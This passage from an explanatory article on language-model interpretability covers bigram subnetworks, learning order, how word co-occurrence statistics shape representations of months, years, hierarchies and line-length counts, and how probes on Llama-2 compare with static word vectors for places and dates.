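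In all eight models tested, with up to a billion parameters, the best reduced network had a correlation above 0.95 with the bigram model. About 10 million weights were enough for nearly the best result, whatever the size of the full model. In Pythia 1B, 1.4 million weights, or 0.17 per cent of those outside the embeddings, were enough for a correlation of 0.959. The first MLP contained the largest share of these weights. On its own, this reduced network produces text such as "the most of the most popular in the first time", in which each word plausibly follows the last.

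Removing those same weights from the full model ruins its output. GPT-2 Large then produces only line breaks when given the start of a sentence. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights, spread over the layers in the same way, makes almost no difference.

One control complicates this result. Chang and Bergen also searched for bigram subnetworks in networks with random weights, and reported these correlations with the bigram model:

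| Network | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Full trained model | 0.690 | 0.632 |
| Best subnetwork of the trained model | 0.964 | 0.987 |
| Best subnetwork with all weights random | 0.787 | 0.896 |
| Best subnetwork with random layers but trained embedding and unembedding | 0.965 | 0.986 |
| Trained embedding and unembedding alone | 0.305 | 0.628 |

The search finds an equally good bigram predictor among random weights when the trained embedding and unembedding stay in place, so a high correlation doesn't show that the trained layers hold the bigram table. Much of the information is in the embedding and unembedding, although something between them has to turn it into predictions.

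The damage from removing the subnetwork is better evidence that the trained model uses those weights, but it does not show what the model uses them for. Chang and Bergen also found that the first layer converts activations from a format close to the current token's embedding into one closer to the final prediction. Losing that conversion would make any prediction worse, including those unrelated to bigrams. A more specific test would be to edit a few of the weights and see whether only the expected word pairs change.

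Pruning gives more support. Chang and Bergen trained other masks to preserve the full model's predictions with as few weights as possible, an objective that did not involve bigrams. The smallest of these networks behaved more like a bigram model than like the full model. In Pythia 1B, one such network contained 38 per cent of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. When a network can keep only a few weights, much of what remains is bigram prediction. Chang and Bergen do not claim that the full model makes a bigram prediction as a step towards its final one.

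### Simple statistics first

Networks learn these statistics in a regular order. Tyler Chang and colleagues compared small transformers with n-gram models throughout training in a 2024 study, which Trott describes in *How a model got its weights*. The transformers' predictions were most similar to token frequencies at around step 1,000, and then to bigrams, trigrams, 4-grams and 5-grams in turn. Training on artificial languages can begin similarly. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) identifies an initial trigram-learning stage in transformers trained on sentences from an invented grammar.

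*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect networks to learn short n-grams before longer ones. It writes the expected loss as a sum of terms that depend on averages over the data. If each token is represented as a list of zeros with a single 1 at its place in the vocabulary, averaging these lists gives the token frequencies. Averaging the products of entries for neighbouring tokens gives the bigram frequencies, and products over more tokens give the frequencies of longer n-grams. When training starts from random weights, the terms for longer n-grams should contribute little to the loss, so training should fit the short ones first. The argument relies on assumptions about how the loss behaves, so it doesn't prove that training follows this order.

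The weights may also reflect these counts directly. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) uses the leading terms of the training gradient to approximate a transformer's weights in terms of corpus statistics. These statistics include bigram probabilities, a measure of which tokens follow similar words, and an average of the tokens in each token's context.

The network retains bigram information even after the full model's predictions become less like bigram predictions. In Pythia 1B, Chang and Bergen's subnetworks matched bigrams best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model did. Later in training, subnetworks needed more weights to match bigrams equally well. With 500,000 weights, the estimated correlation fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at step 143,000. Chang and Bergen suggest that training partly reuses these weights for more refined predictions.

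### Fitting predictions with n-grams

Other researchers study a model's predictions instead of its weights, and measure how well n-grams reproduce them. Nguyen built rules that keep each of the last few tokens, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard, and then count which tokens followed the resulting pattern in the training text. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule uses all three words, another drops "tired", and a third accepts any word in its place. With up to seven tokens of context there are 378 distinct rules.

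For each context, Nguyen chose the rule whose prediction was closest to the transformer's. The chosen rule predicted the same top word as the transformer 79 per cent of the time on a corpus of simple children's stories, and 68 per cent of the time on Wikipedia. The fit tended to be best in contexts where models trained on the same data in different orders agreed, including some rare ones.

But the method uses the transformer's answer to choose the rule. If the rules predict several different words, much of the method's success depends on choosing the right rule. Nguyen offers the rules only as a description and does not explain how a transformer would choose among them.

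In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used the same weighted sum for every context to predict the log-probability that a model gives to a word. The sum combines the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. They fitted the weights separately for each of more than 1,400 snapshots of models in training, with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. The test sentences did not occur in the training data.

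After the first 128 training steps, the three measures explained at least half of the variance in every model. The share they explained peaked early in training, when word frequency mattered most, at 86 to 98 per cent depending on the model. It later fell furthest in the largest models, whose predictions also moved further from single-word frequencies and bigrams than those of smaller models.

A close fit of this kind is not evidence that a network stores the counts, because any good predictor will often agree with them. For example, a program that predicts "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound will match the bigram counts for thousands of nouns without storing any counts. It will also handle newly invented nouns, which have no counts.

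Michaelov and colleagues' comparison of model designs shows that outputs reveal little about mechanism. Besides transformers, they trained Mamba and RWKV models, which carry information forward in a running summary of the text instead of looking back with standard attention heads. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities from all three designs correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, and all three passed through the same phases.

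Errors are more informative, because two good methods agree when both are right but have less reason to make the same mistakes. Michaelov and colleagues found that models still give common words too much probability relative to their 5-gram probability, which fits the bias Stolfo and colleagues observed in Pythia 410M. But 5-gram estimates are unreliable for rare sequences, and word frequency may partly compensate for that in the weighted sum.

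A single network can even match the same statistic in two ways. Belrose and colleagues generated sequences from the bigram probabilities of Pythia's training corpus, so that each token depended only on the one before, and measured the models' loss on them during training. The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. At the first low point, the loss was the same at every position in a sequence, as expected if the models relied on bigram statistics learned from the corpus. Later in training, the largest model's loss fell as the sequence went on, which suggests that the network was estimating the statistics from the sequence itself.

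## Months, years and line lengths: shapes that follow from the statistics

A network can store bigram probabilities pair by pair, but some patterns inside language models involve a whole family of words. When a model's activations for the twelve months are plotted along the directions in which they vary most, the months lie on a circle in calendar order. Years lie along an open curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives these shapes from word counts, and is the strongest case so far that the statistics of text determine a representation.

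### From counts to vectors

The derivation starts from how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict. Let Pᵢ be the share of words in the corpus that are word i, and Pᵢⱼ the share of nearby word pairs that consist of i and j. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal Pᵢ × Pⱼ. *Pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, compares the two:

PMI = log( Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ) )

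A pair that co-occurs exactly as often as chance predicts has a PMI of 0. A pair that co-occurs twice as often has a PMI of 0.69, and one that co-occurs half as often has −0.69. For a pair that never co-occurs the PMI is minus infinity, which is awkward to calculate with, so Karkada and colleagues use a close substitute, the normalized co-occurrence:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − Pᵢ Pⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + Pᵢ Pⱼ)

This always lies between −2 and 2. It is 0.67 for a pair at twice the chance rate and −0.67 for a pair at half that rate.

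Word2vec learns static word embeddings by moving the vectors of co-occurring words towards each other and the vectors of unrelated words apart. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that this is roughly the same as looking for vectors whose dot products match the table M. With 25,000 words and only 1,000 numbers per word, an exact match is usually impossible, but the best match can be built from the *eigenvectors* of M. An eigenvector is a list with one number per word that, when multiplied by M, gives the same list times a constant, the *eigenvalue*. The best embedding takes the 1,000 eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues and scales each by the square root of its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector then supplies one number for every word.

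The counts therefore determine the embedding, apart from a rotation, given an assumption about how training starts. The assumption is needed because word2vec normally gives each word two vectors, one for when it is the central word and one for when it is a neighbour, and training only constrains the dot products between the two sets. One can stretch all the vectors in one set and undo this in the other without changing any prediction. Karkada and colleagues get a unique shape by assuming that the two sets start training as rotated copies of each other, so even in this simple case the shape depends on how training starts as well as on the counts.

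### Four seasons by hand

A small invented table of normalized co-occurrences shows where the circle comes from. Neighbouring seasons have a value of 0.4 and opposite seasons 0.1.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. Mathematicians call such a table *circulant*. Its entries depend only on how far apart two seasons are, a property Karkada and colleagues call *translation symmetry*.

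This circulant table is symmetric, meaning it reads the same by rows and by columns. All symmetric circulant tables of this size have the same four eigenvectors, and only the eigenvalues depend on the numbers in the table.

| Eigenvector (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
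| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3 |

We can check (1, 0, −1, 0) by multiplying it by each row. The winter row gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the spring row 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, the summer row 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and the autumn row 0. The result, (0.9, 0, −0.9, 0), is 0.9 times the original list.

To get the embedding, one rescales each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplies it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The eigenvector of ones gives all four seasons the same number, 0.69, so it doesn't distinguish them. The two with an eigenvalue of 0.9 put winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). They are evenly spaced around a circle, in calendar order. The shape is a circle rather than an ellipse because the two eigenvalues are equal, which follows from the symmetry of the table. The last eigenvector raises winter and summer by 0.27 and lowers spring and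 autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle.

Different counts would give a different shape. If opposite seasons had a value of 0.4 and neighbours 0.1, the eigenvalue of the alternating pattern would be 1.2 and those of the circle only 0.6. The main division would then separate winter and summer from spring and autumn.

### Months, years and states

Karkada and colleagues prove the general version. If words are evenly spaced around a loop and their co-occurrence depends only on the distance between them, then each direction of the embedding is a sine or cosine wave around the loop. On English Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of two months falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them. With many evenly spaced words and that kind of decay, the wave that completes n cycles a year has the amplitude

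aₙ = √( 2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²) )

up to a factor that is the same for all n. Here σ is a span of time, measured in half-years, and the longer it is, the more slowly co-occurrence fades. If σ is 0.5, or three months, the once-a-year wave is about 1.8 times as large as the twice-a-year wave. The slowest waves dominate, so a plot of the two main directions is a circle, and the next direction adds the saddle.

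Years do not wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve instead of a loop. Karkada and colleagues compared the predictions with embeddings from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with activations from Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "In the year 1776". In both, the months formed the predicted loop and the years formed the predicted curve.

The curve for years in the Wikipedia embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, where the theory no longer fits. Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that how often they co-occur with other years depends on more than the interval between them. This breaks the symmetry that the predicted shape depends on. In Gemma, years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have more similar activations than the theory predicts. Gemma's tokenizer splits years into single digits, so this part of the geometry comes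 from the tokenizer.

Because states on a map are not evenly spaced, Karkada and colleagues had to calculate their eigenvectors numerically. They filled a table for the 48 contiguous US states using only the distances between their centres. The table's leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, and similar patterns appeared in the word embeddings, in Gemma 2 2B and in a Google model that converts whole texts into vectors. For Gemma, they first set aside the largest pattern, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. A linear probe can approximate a straight line by adding a few slowly varying waves, which helps explain why probes recover dates and city coordinates so easily.

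The simplest form of the theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but for Wikipedia text about half of its eigenvalues are negative. Karkada and colleagues report that the predictions are still right about the shapes and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute size.

### Removing the month pairs

Karkada and colleagues removed the month-to-month counts by resetting the co-occurrence of every pair of months to its chance value, which fills that part of M with zeros. They left the rest of the 25,000-word table as it was and computed embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors even came close to the deleted values.

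The other words in the table supplied the missing information. "Ski" occurs near "December" more than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose, to simplify, that a year has two equally long seasons. Winter words are 1.5 times as common as their yearly average in winter and 0.5 times as common in summer, summer words are the reverse, and within each season words occur independently of one another. Two winter words then co-occur at

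½ (1.5 × 1.5) + ½ (0.5 × 0.5) = 1.25

times the chance rate, and a winter word and a summer word at

½ (1.5 × 0.5) + ½ (0.5 × 1.5) = 0.75

times. No word affects any other here. The season affects all of them, and it is a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that influences which words appear.

Karkada and colleagues work this out for a season that changes continuously. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deleted block always has 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, the deletion is too small to disturb the leading eigenvectors, and an embedding of limited width keeps only those eigenvectors. In the simplest version of the theory, an embedding with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the deleted block as zeros, so the circle survives partly because the embedding is narrow.

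One test of the explanation used a table of only 22 words: the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs deleted. The months came out in the right order, but not when the numbers "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, replaced the seasonal words. Adding more words alongside the months reduced the error, and seasonal words reduced it faster than random ones.

The table as a whole thus determines the circle. The embedding does not simply store the month-to-month counts, because it hardly changed when they did. It does record other counts, those between months and seasonal words, as a static embedding must by construction. But no particular set of those counts seems to matter much, since they all reflect the season.

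### Animals, birds and owls

Nested categories also leave a pattern in the counts. Owls, for instance, are birds, birds are animals, and animals are organisms. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, took such relations from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. They found that the normalized co-occurrence of two words falls, again roughly exponentially, with the number of steps between them in the hierarchy.

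They prove that a table with this property has eigenvectors that divide the hierarchy from the top down. Their example has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. With the rate of decay they fitted, the eigenvector that separates plants from animals has an eigenvalue of about 2.7, while the two that separate flowers from trees and birds from fish have eigenvalues of about 1.8 each. So the broad division accounts for more of the variation among the vectors than either of the finer ones.

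Nava and Wyart tested this on many 15-word hierarchies from WordNet. The leading directions in both word2vec-style embeddings and the unembedding of Gemma 2B matched the theory far better than they did after random relabelling.

This competes with an explanation based on usefulness. In 2025 Park and colleagues reported that the direction for a narrow category is roughly the direction for the broader one plus a perpendicular refinement. They reasoned that this lets a model change "bird" to "fish" without affecting "animal". Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in vectors computed from their fitted co-occurrence curve alone. They conclude that the arrangement may be useful but that usefulness does not produce it. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that co-occurrence counts are enough to produce the pattern. The pattern is therefore not evidence of a special mechanism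 for hierarchies, but usefulness could still have contributed to it in Gemma.

### Where the proofs stop

All these proofs are about static word embeddings. For language models, the studies show only that the shapes resemble the predicted ones, because none of them retrained a model on text with altered month or category statistics to see whether the shape changed.

A transformer can also use context to change the representations it starts with. In Wikipedia embeddings, "may" sits off the circle of months because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues leave it out when they calculate the main directions. Gemma 2 2B has the same distortion through all its layers when the prompt is just the name of the month. If the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer and May moves towards its place on the circle. A static embedding cannot adjust to context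 in this way, and the theory does not describe how a transformer does it.

The statistics fix less about how models represent numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that transformers, older network designs and static embeddings all learn number vectors with strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. A linear classifier can use the vectors from only some of these models to tell, for example, which numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 10. The paper proves that the waves are necessary for this but not sufficient. The data seem to determine the waves, but whether a model also learns vectors that a linear classifier can use this way depends on the network design, the tokenizer and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) as well as the data.

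### Similar contexts with no next word in common

Co-occurrence explains the similarity of two words by the neighbours they share. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this to whole contexts, using a table with a row for each context and a column for each possible next token. Contexts with similar next tokens get similar vectors. But most long contexts occur only once in a corpus. Two such contexts with different next tokens have nothing in common in the table, even if their meanings are similar.

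In this situation theory predicts *neural collapse*, an effect first described in classifiers. If training continues after the loss is close to zero, the representations of all examples with the same label converge to one point, and the points for different labels become equally far apart. Pictures of cars are then as far from pictures of trucks as from pictures of dogs. If this happened in a language model, its representations would no longer reflect which contexts are alike.

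Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on three invented languages to see what happens before training reaches that point. In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs consists of an identification number, a shade such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle". The network must predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The loss treats every pair of labels as equally different, even "red circle" and "red square".

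Early in training, the networks nevertheless grouped inputs by shared colour and shape. By epoch 30 (an epoch is one pass through the data), inputs that shared more attributes had more similar activations in the largest model. By epoch 10,000 this pattern had weakened, and the activations had moved towards the equal spacing that theory predicts. Larger models grouped inputs more strongly early on and later came closer to equal spacing, so limited capacity did not cause the early grouping. The other two languages, one with a simple sentence template and one with nested phrases, showed the same rise and decline, although narrow networks kept more of the grouping in the nested language.

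Zhao and colleagues got the same sequence without attention, using a much simpler model that adds up the vectors of the input words and rescales the sum to length 1. Under some assumptions about the starting weights, they prove that the first training step moves similarities towards shared attributes, and that the lowest possible loss requires equal spacing.

This structure does have a statistical basis, because the counts that link single input words to labels overlap even though the counts for whole contexts don't. "Dark red", for example, appears in inputs with four different labels, all of them red shapes. The experiments fit the evidence that networks learn simple statistics before complex ones, and they suggest that the simple ones can leave behind a geometry that the full next-token distribution doesn't require. They also show that the same network trained on the same dataset can have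 two different geometries, depending on when training stops. Language models usually see most of their text only once, so their training might stop long before collapse. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether it does, and how much the short contexts at the start of a text, which do recur, contribute to the structure.

By contrast, *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty, November 2026) reports no circle in the activations of transformers trained to memorise which of 60 items follows which around a closed loop. The transformers were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but the rank correlation between items' distance in the activations and their distance around the loop was only 0.04. It rose to 0.63 when the items instead formed a graph with many local links and a few random long ones. The researchers conclude that memorising relations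 doesn't require a geometry that reflects them, especially when the items are interchangeable.

The loop has perfect translation symmetry, but it doesn't contradict the theory of months, because a circle also requires co-occurrence to decay gradually with distance. Months two apart co-occur more than months five apart, which makes the slow waves dominate. In the loop, each item is paired only with its successor. Factorizing that table gives every wave the same strength, so the items come out equally far apart.

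*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports geometric arrangements in networks trained on a task that consisted of memorising separate facts. A plain lookup table would have been just as compact and easier to find, so it is unclear why the networks arranged the facts geometrically.

### Counting characters to break a line

Months and years appear in text as words that can be counted, but no token marks the fortieth character of a line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. Scott Alexander used this line-break example to argue against the idea that a next-token predictor only thinks about next tokens.

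Suppose lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum" followed by a full stop. The word, the full stop and the space before them take ten characters, which will not fit, so the next token should be a line break. The relevant corpus statistic is the probability of a line break given all the preceding text. To estimate it, the network needs the length of the line so far, the line width, and the likely length of the next word.

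Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places. They then averaged its early-layer activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. A linear probe could still predict the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect).

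This curve is a representation in the strict sense, because interventions showed that the network uses it. Setting the activations in these dimensions to zero increased the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they altered only the six dimensions.

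They could also trace how the model uses the character count. Other activations represent the line width on a curve similar to the one for the count, and certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Such a head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and their combined output gives a finer estimate of the space left than any one head could. Late in the network, the model represents the space left and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

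Heads in the first layer estimate the number of characters since the last line break by counting about four per token, then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Four is roughly the average length of a token, so the model appears to have built a simple corpus statistic into a procedure that works for lines of any width. Training a second model on text with longer words would test this.

The procedure can also go wrong when prose contains characters from code. In files that record changes to computer code, the characters "@@" separate sections, and some of the counting heads attend to them as they would to a line break. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, those heads attended to it there too, and the model got worse at predicting line breaks. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect, and the few that badly disrupted the prediction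 were mostly common in code, such as "}}" and "||". A learned association can evidently interfere with a general method in the same network.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same ability in models with public weights, using lines of 150 characters. The largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, predicted 19.7 per cent of line breaks correctly, while Pythia 410M, with about a quarter of the parameters, predicted 63.8 per cent. T-Tech suspects that Pythia's training data contained more text with fixed line widths. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in tokenizer and design. The stronger models had curves like Haiku's, but three dimensions usually captured nearly all of the variation, and the count was easiest to decode in later layers.

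### Why the count follows a curve

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as an efficient way to represent character counts. The network has to tell 41 characters from 42, and so on up to 150. If the counts lay along a straight line with enough space between neighbours, the vectors for large counts would be enormous, and transformers rescale their activations, so vector length carries information poorly. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that twists through six dimensions keeps neighbours distinguishable without very long vectors or so many dimensions. It also produces ripples, in which the similarity between two counts falls as they get further apart, becomes negative and then rises again.

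They illustrated this with a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its nearest neighbours and repels all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, even though the simulation used no text.

Karkada and colleagues interpret the ripples as the faster waves that come from translation symmetry in the data. In their theory, these waves are present even when the embedding has all the dimensions it could use, so the ripples do not require a shortage of dimensions.

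The two explanations share most of their mathematics. Gurnee and colleagues show in an appendix that if the desired similarities form a circulant table, the best approximation in a few dimensions keeps the table's strongest waves, just as a narrow word embedding does. Their simulation also assumes translation symmetry, because the forces depend only on how far apart two points are in the sequence. The explanations differ on where the similarities come from. For the months of the year, Karkada and colleagues can point to a table of counts, and the circle appears in static embeddings, which feed no later computation. Positions in a line are not words, so they have no such table, and the need to tell them apart is the more natural explanation.

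Neither explanation fits the count curve exactly. Haiku represents large counts more coarsely than small ones, which breaks the symmetry, and pure waves explain up to 10 per cent less of the variation than the best possible directions. But the curve is closer to waves than the economy argument alone requires. The heads that compare count and width need to slide the curve along itself with a single linear operation, which is possible with waves but not with most of the rippled curves from the simulation. The way later layers use the curve may therefore have helped to shape it.

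There is some evidence that correlations between words and a shortage of dimensions jointly shape how networks represent words. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of the words present in passages of internet text into fewer dimensions than there were words. Because the words were correlated, the networks arranged them in clusters by meaning and in cycles. Earlier theories of such compression had not predicted this because they assumed uncorrelated features. The arrangement was more common when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so it depended on the training settings as well as on the text.

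## Places, dates, pain and emotion: what probes find and what word vectors already contain

The map of US states that Karkada and colleagues derived from word counts is relevant to a well-known result from three years earlier. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reported that linear probes can read the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events from the activations of Llama-2. The paper concluded that such models learn something more coherent that reflects the real world, rather than only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

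### Coordinates and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark ran lists of names through the models, including 39,585 places such as "Caspian Sea" and 37,539 historical figures such as Cleopatra. They trained the probes on the residual stream at the last token of each name, tested them on names left out of training, and scored the predictions with R². An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

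| What the probe predicts | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Places, whole world | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places, United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places, New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books, 1950–2020 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Dates of *New York Times* headlines, 2010–2020 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. More complicated probes did little better than linear ones. Asking for the location in the prompt made almost no difference, but adding ten random tokens before the name made predictions noticeably worse.

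Researchers had already made rough maps from word counts. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative positions of cities with latent semantic analysis, an early way of turning counts into vectors. Louwerse and Nick Benesh later reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. In 2021 Bastien Liétard and colleagues found that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted city coordinates no better than word2vec. Gurnee and Tegmark thought this earlier work showed little, because it covered a few hundred well-known cities, found fairly weak correlations and used small models. Their own lists were much longer, but they did not test word vectors on them.

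### The same test on word vectors

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) ran that missing comparison. It kept the lists of world places and historical figures, the split between training and test names, and the linear probes, but replaced Llama-2's activations with static word embeddings. The vector for "Caspian Sea" was the average of the vectors for "Caspian" and "sea", so no network processed the name.

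Three standard sets of word vectors (GloVe, word2vec and fastText) gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. Llama-2-7B reached 0.88 and 0.78 in the same study. Word vectors do much worse than Llama-2, but well enough to show that word associations contain a good deal of geography and history.

Barenholtz also looked for words whose vectors resemble those of places further east, west, north or south. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western places were closer to the names of American universities such as "Purdue" and "Baylor". Southern places were closer to "dengue" and "Mozambican". Similarity to such words correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, even though none of them names a coordinate.

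Averaging word vectors gives every place called London the same vector, so Barenholtz tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. Wikipedia2Vec fits each vector to both the words around links to the article and the articles connected with it. These vectors exist for 89 per cent of the places and 63 per cent of the figures, and the table compares all the methods on those names only.

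| Source of the vectors | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Year of death: R² | Year of death: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
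| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places and come within 0.02 of Llama-2's on years of death, but their median error on places is twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama-2's. The two measures give different results because R² depends on squared errors, so a few large misses can dominate it. For example, four errors of 10 degrees have about the same sum of squares as three errors of 2 degrees and one of 19.7, but the median error is 10 in the first case and 2 in the second. Pythia probably places most names fairly well and a few very badly, while the article vectors are moderately wrong about most names.

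The article vectors also had two advantages over the language models. Barenholtz matched each name to the right article beforehand, whereas a transformer has to work out from the name alone which place or person it refers to. Wikipedia2Vec was also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the lists. Barenholtz acknowledges both points and presents the article vectors as an existence proof. They show that fixed associations can support most of the probe's performance once the place has been identified, but not how Llama-2 reaches its better result.

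### Countries and centuries

A high R² does not require a detailed map. Barenholtz calculated the score of an *oracle* that is given each place's correct country and always predicts that country's average coordinates. It scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any language model, although it puts all the places in France at one point. A similar oracle for historical figures, given only the century of death, scored 1.00 after rounding.

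Gurnee and Tegmark anticipated this difficulty. If Llama-2 only had a separate direction for each country, a probe could learn to multiply each direction by that country's latitude and add up the results. The model would then contain only a list of countries, with the geography supplied by the probe.

To measure finer detail, Barenholtz correlated predicted and true positions within each country, and predicted and true years of death within each century. Llama-2's correlations within countries were 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, no method's correlation exceeded 0.14. Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for that country. This removed all the detail within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and to 0.94 for longitude, so most of that detail was error. Barenholtz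 concludes that the transformers' advantage lies mainly in sorting names into the right country or century, which richer word associations would be expected to improve.

For dates, this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Years spread evenly over one century have a standard deviation of about 29 years, while that of the figures with article vectors is 482 years. Even a genuine timeline would struggle to order people within a century if its typical error were a century or more. Suppose that a probe's errors are random and equally large everywhere. Its correlation within groups should then be

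r = a / √(1 + a²), where a = s √( R² / (1 − R²) )

and s is the spread within groups divided by the overall spread. For years of death s is about 0.06. For latitude and longitude, the shares of variance that Barenholtz reports give 0.20 and 0.17.

| Correlation within groups | GloVe: expected | GloVe: found | Llama-2-7B: expected | Llama-2-7B: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude, within countries | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
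| Longitude, within countries | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Year of death, within centuries | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The correlations for dates are almost exactly what a blurred timeline would produce, whereas a model that only sorted people by century would have a correlation of zero. The correlations for places are lower than a blurred map would produce, so sorting by country seems to account for part of the accuracy on places.

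Llama-2 also contains more local geography than these figures suggest. When Barenholtz removed the part of the model's activations that country membership could predict, R² fell to almost zero. But a new probe trained on the remainder ordered places within countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe had to fit the whole world with one direction for latitude and one for longitude, and getting the country right accounted for most of the fit it could achieve.

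Testing static vectors on the lists that Barenholtz did not use would be more revealing, but nobody has yet reported those results. Llama-2-7B reached 0.80 on a list of places within the US and 0.79 on songs, films and books spanning 70 years. Sorting places by country or works by century cannot explain these scores, although sorting by state or decade might.

### Leaving out whole regions

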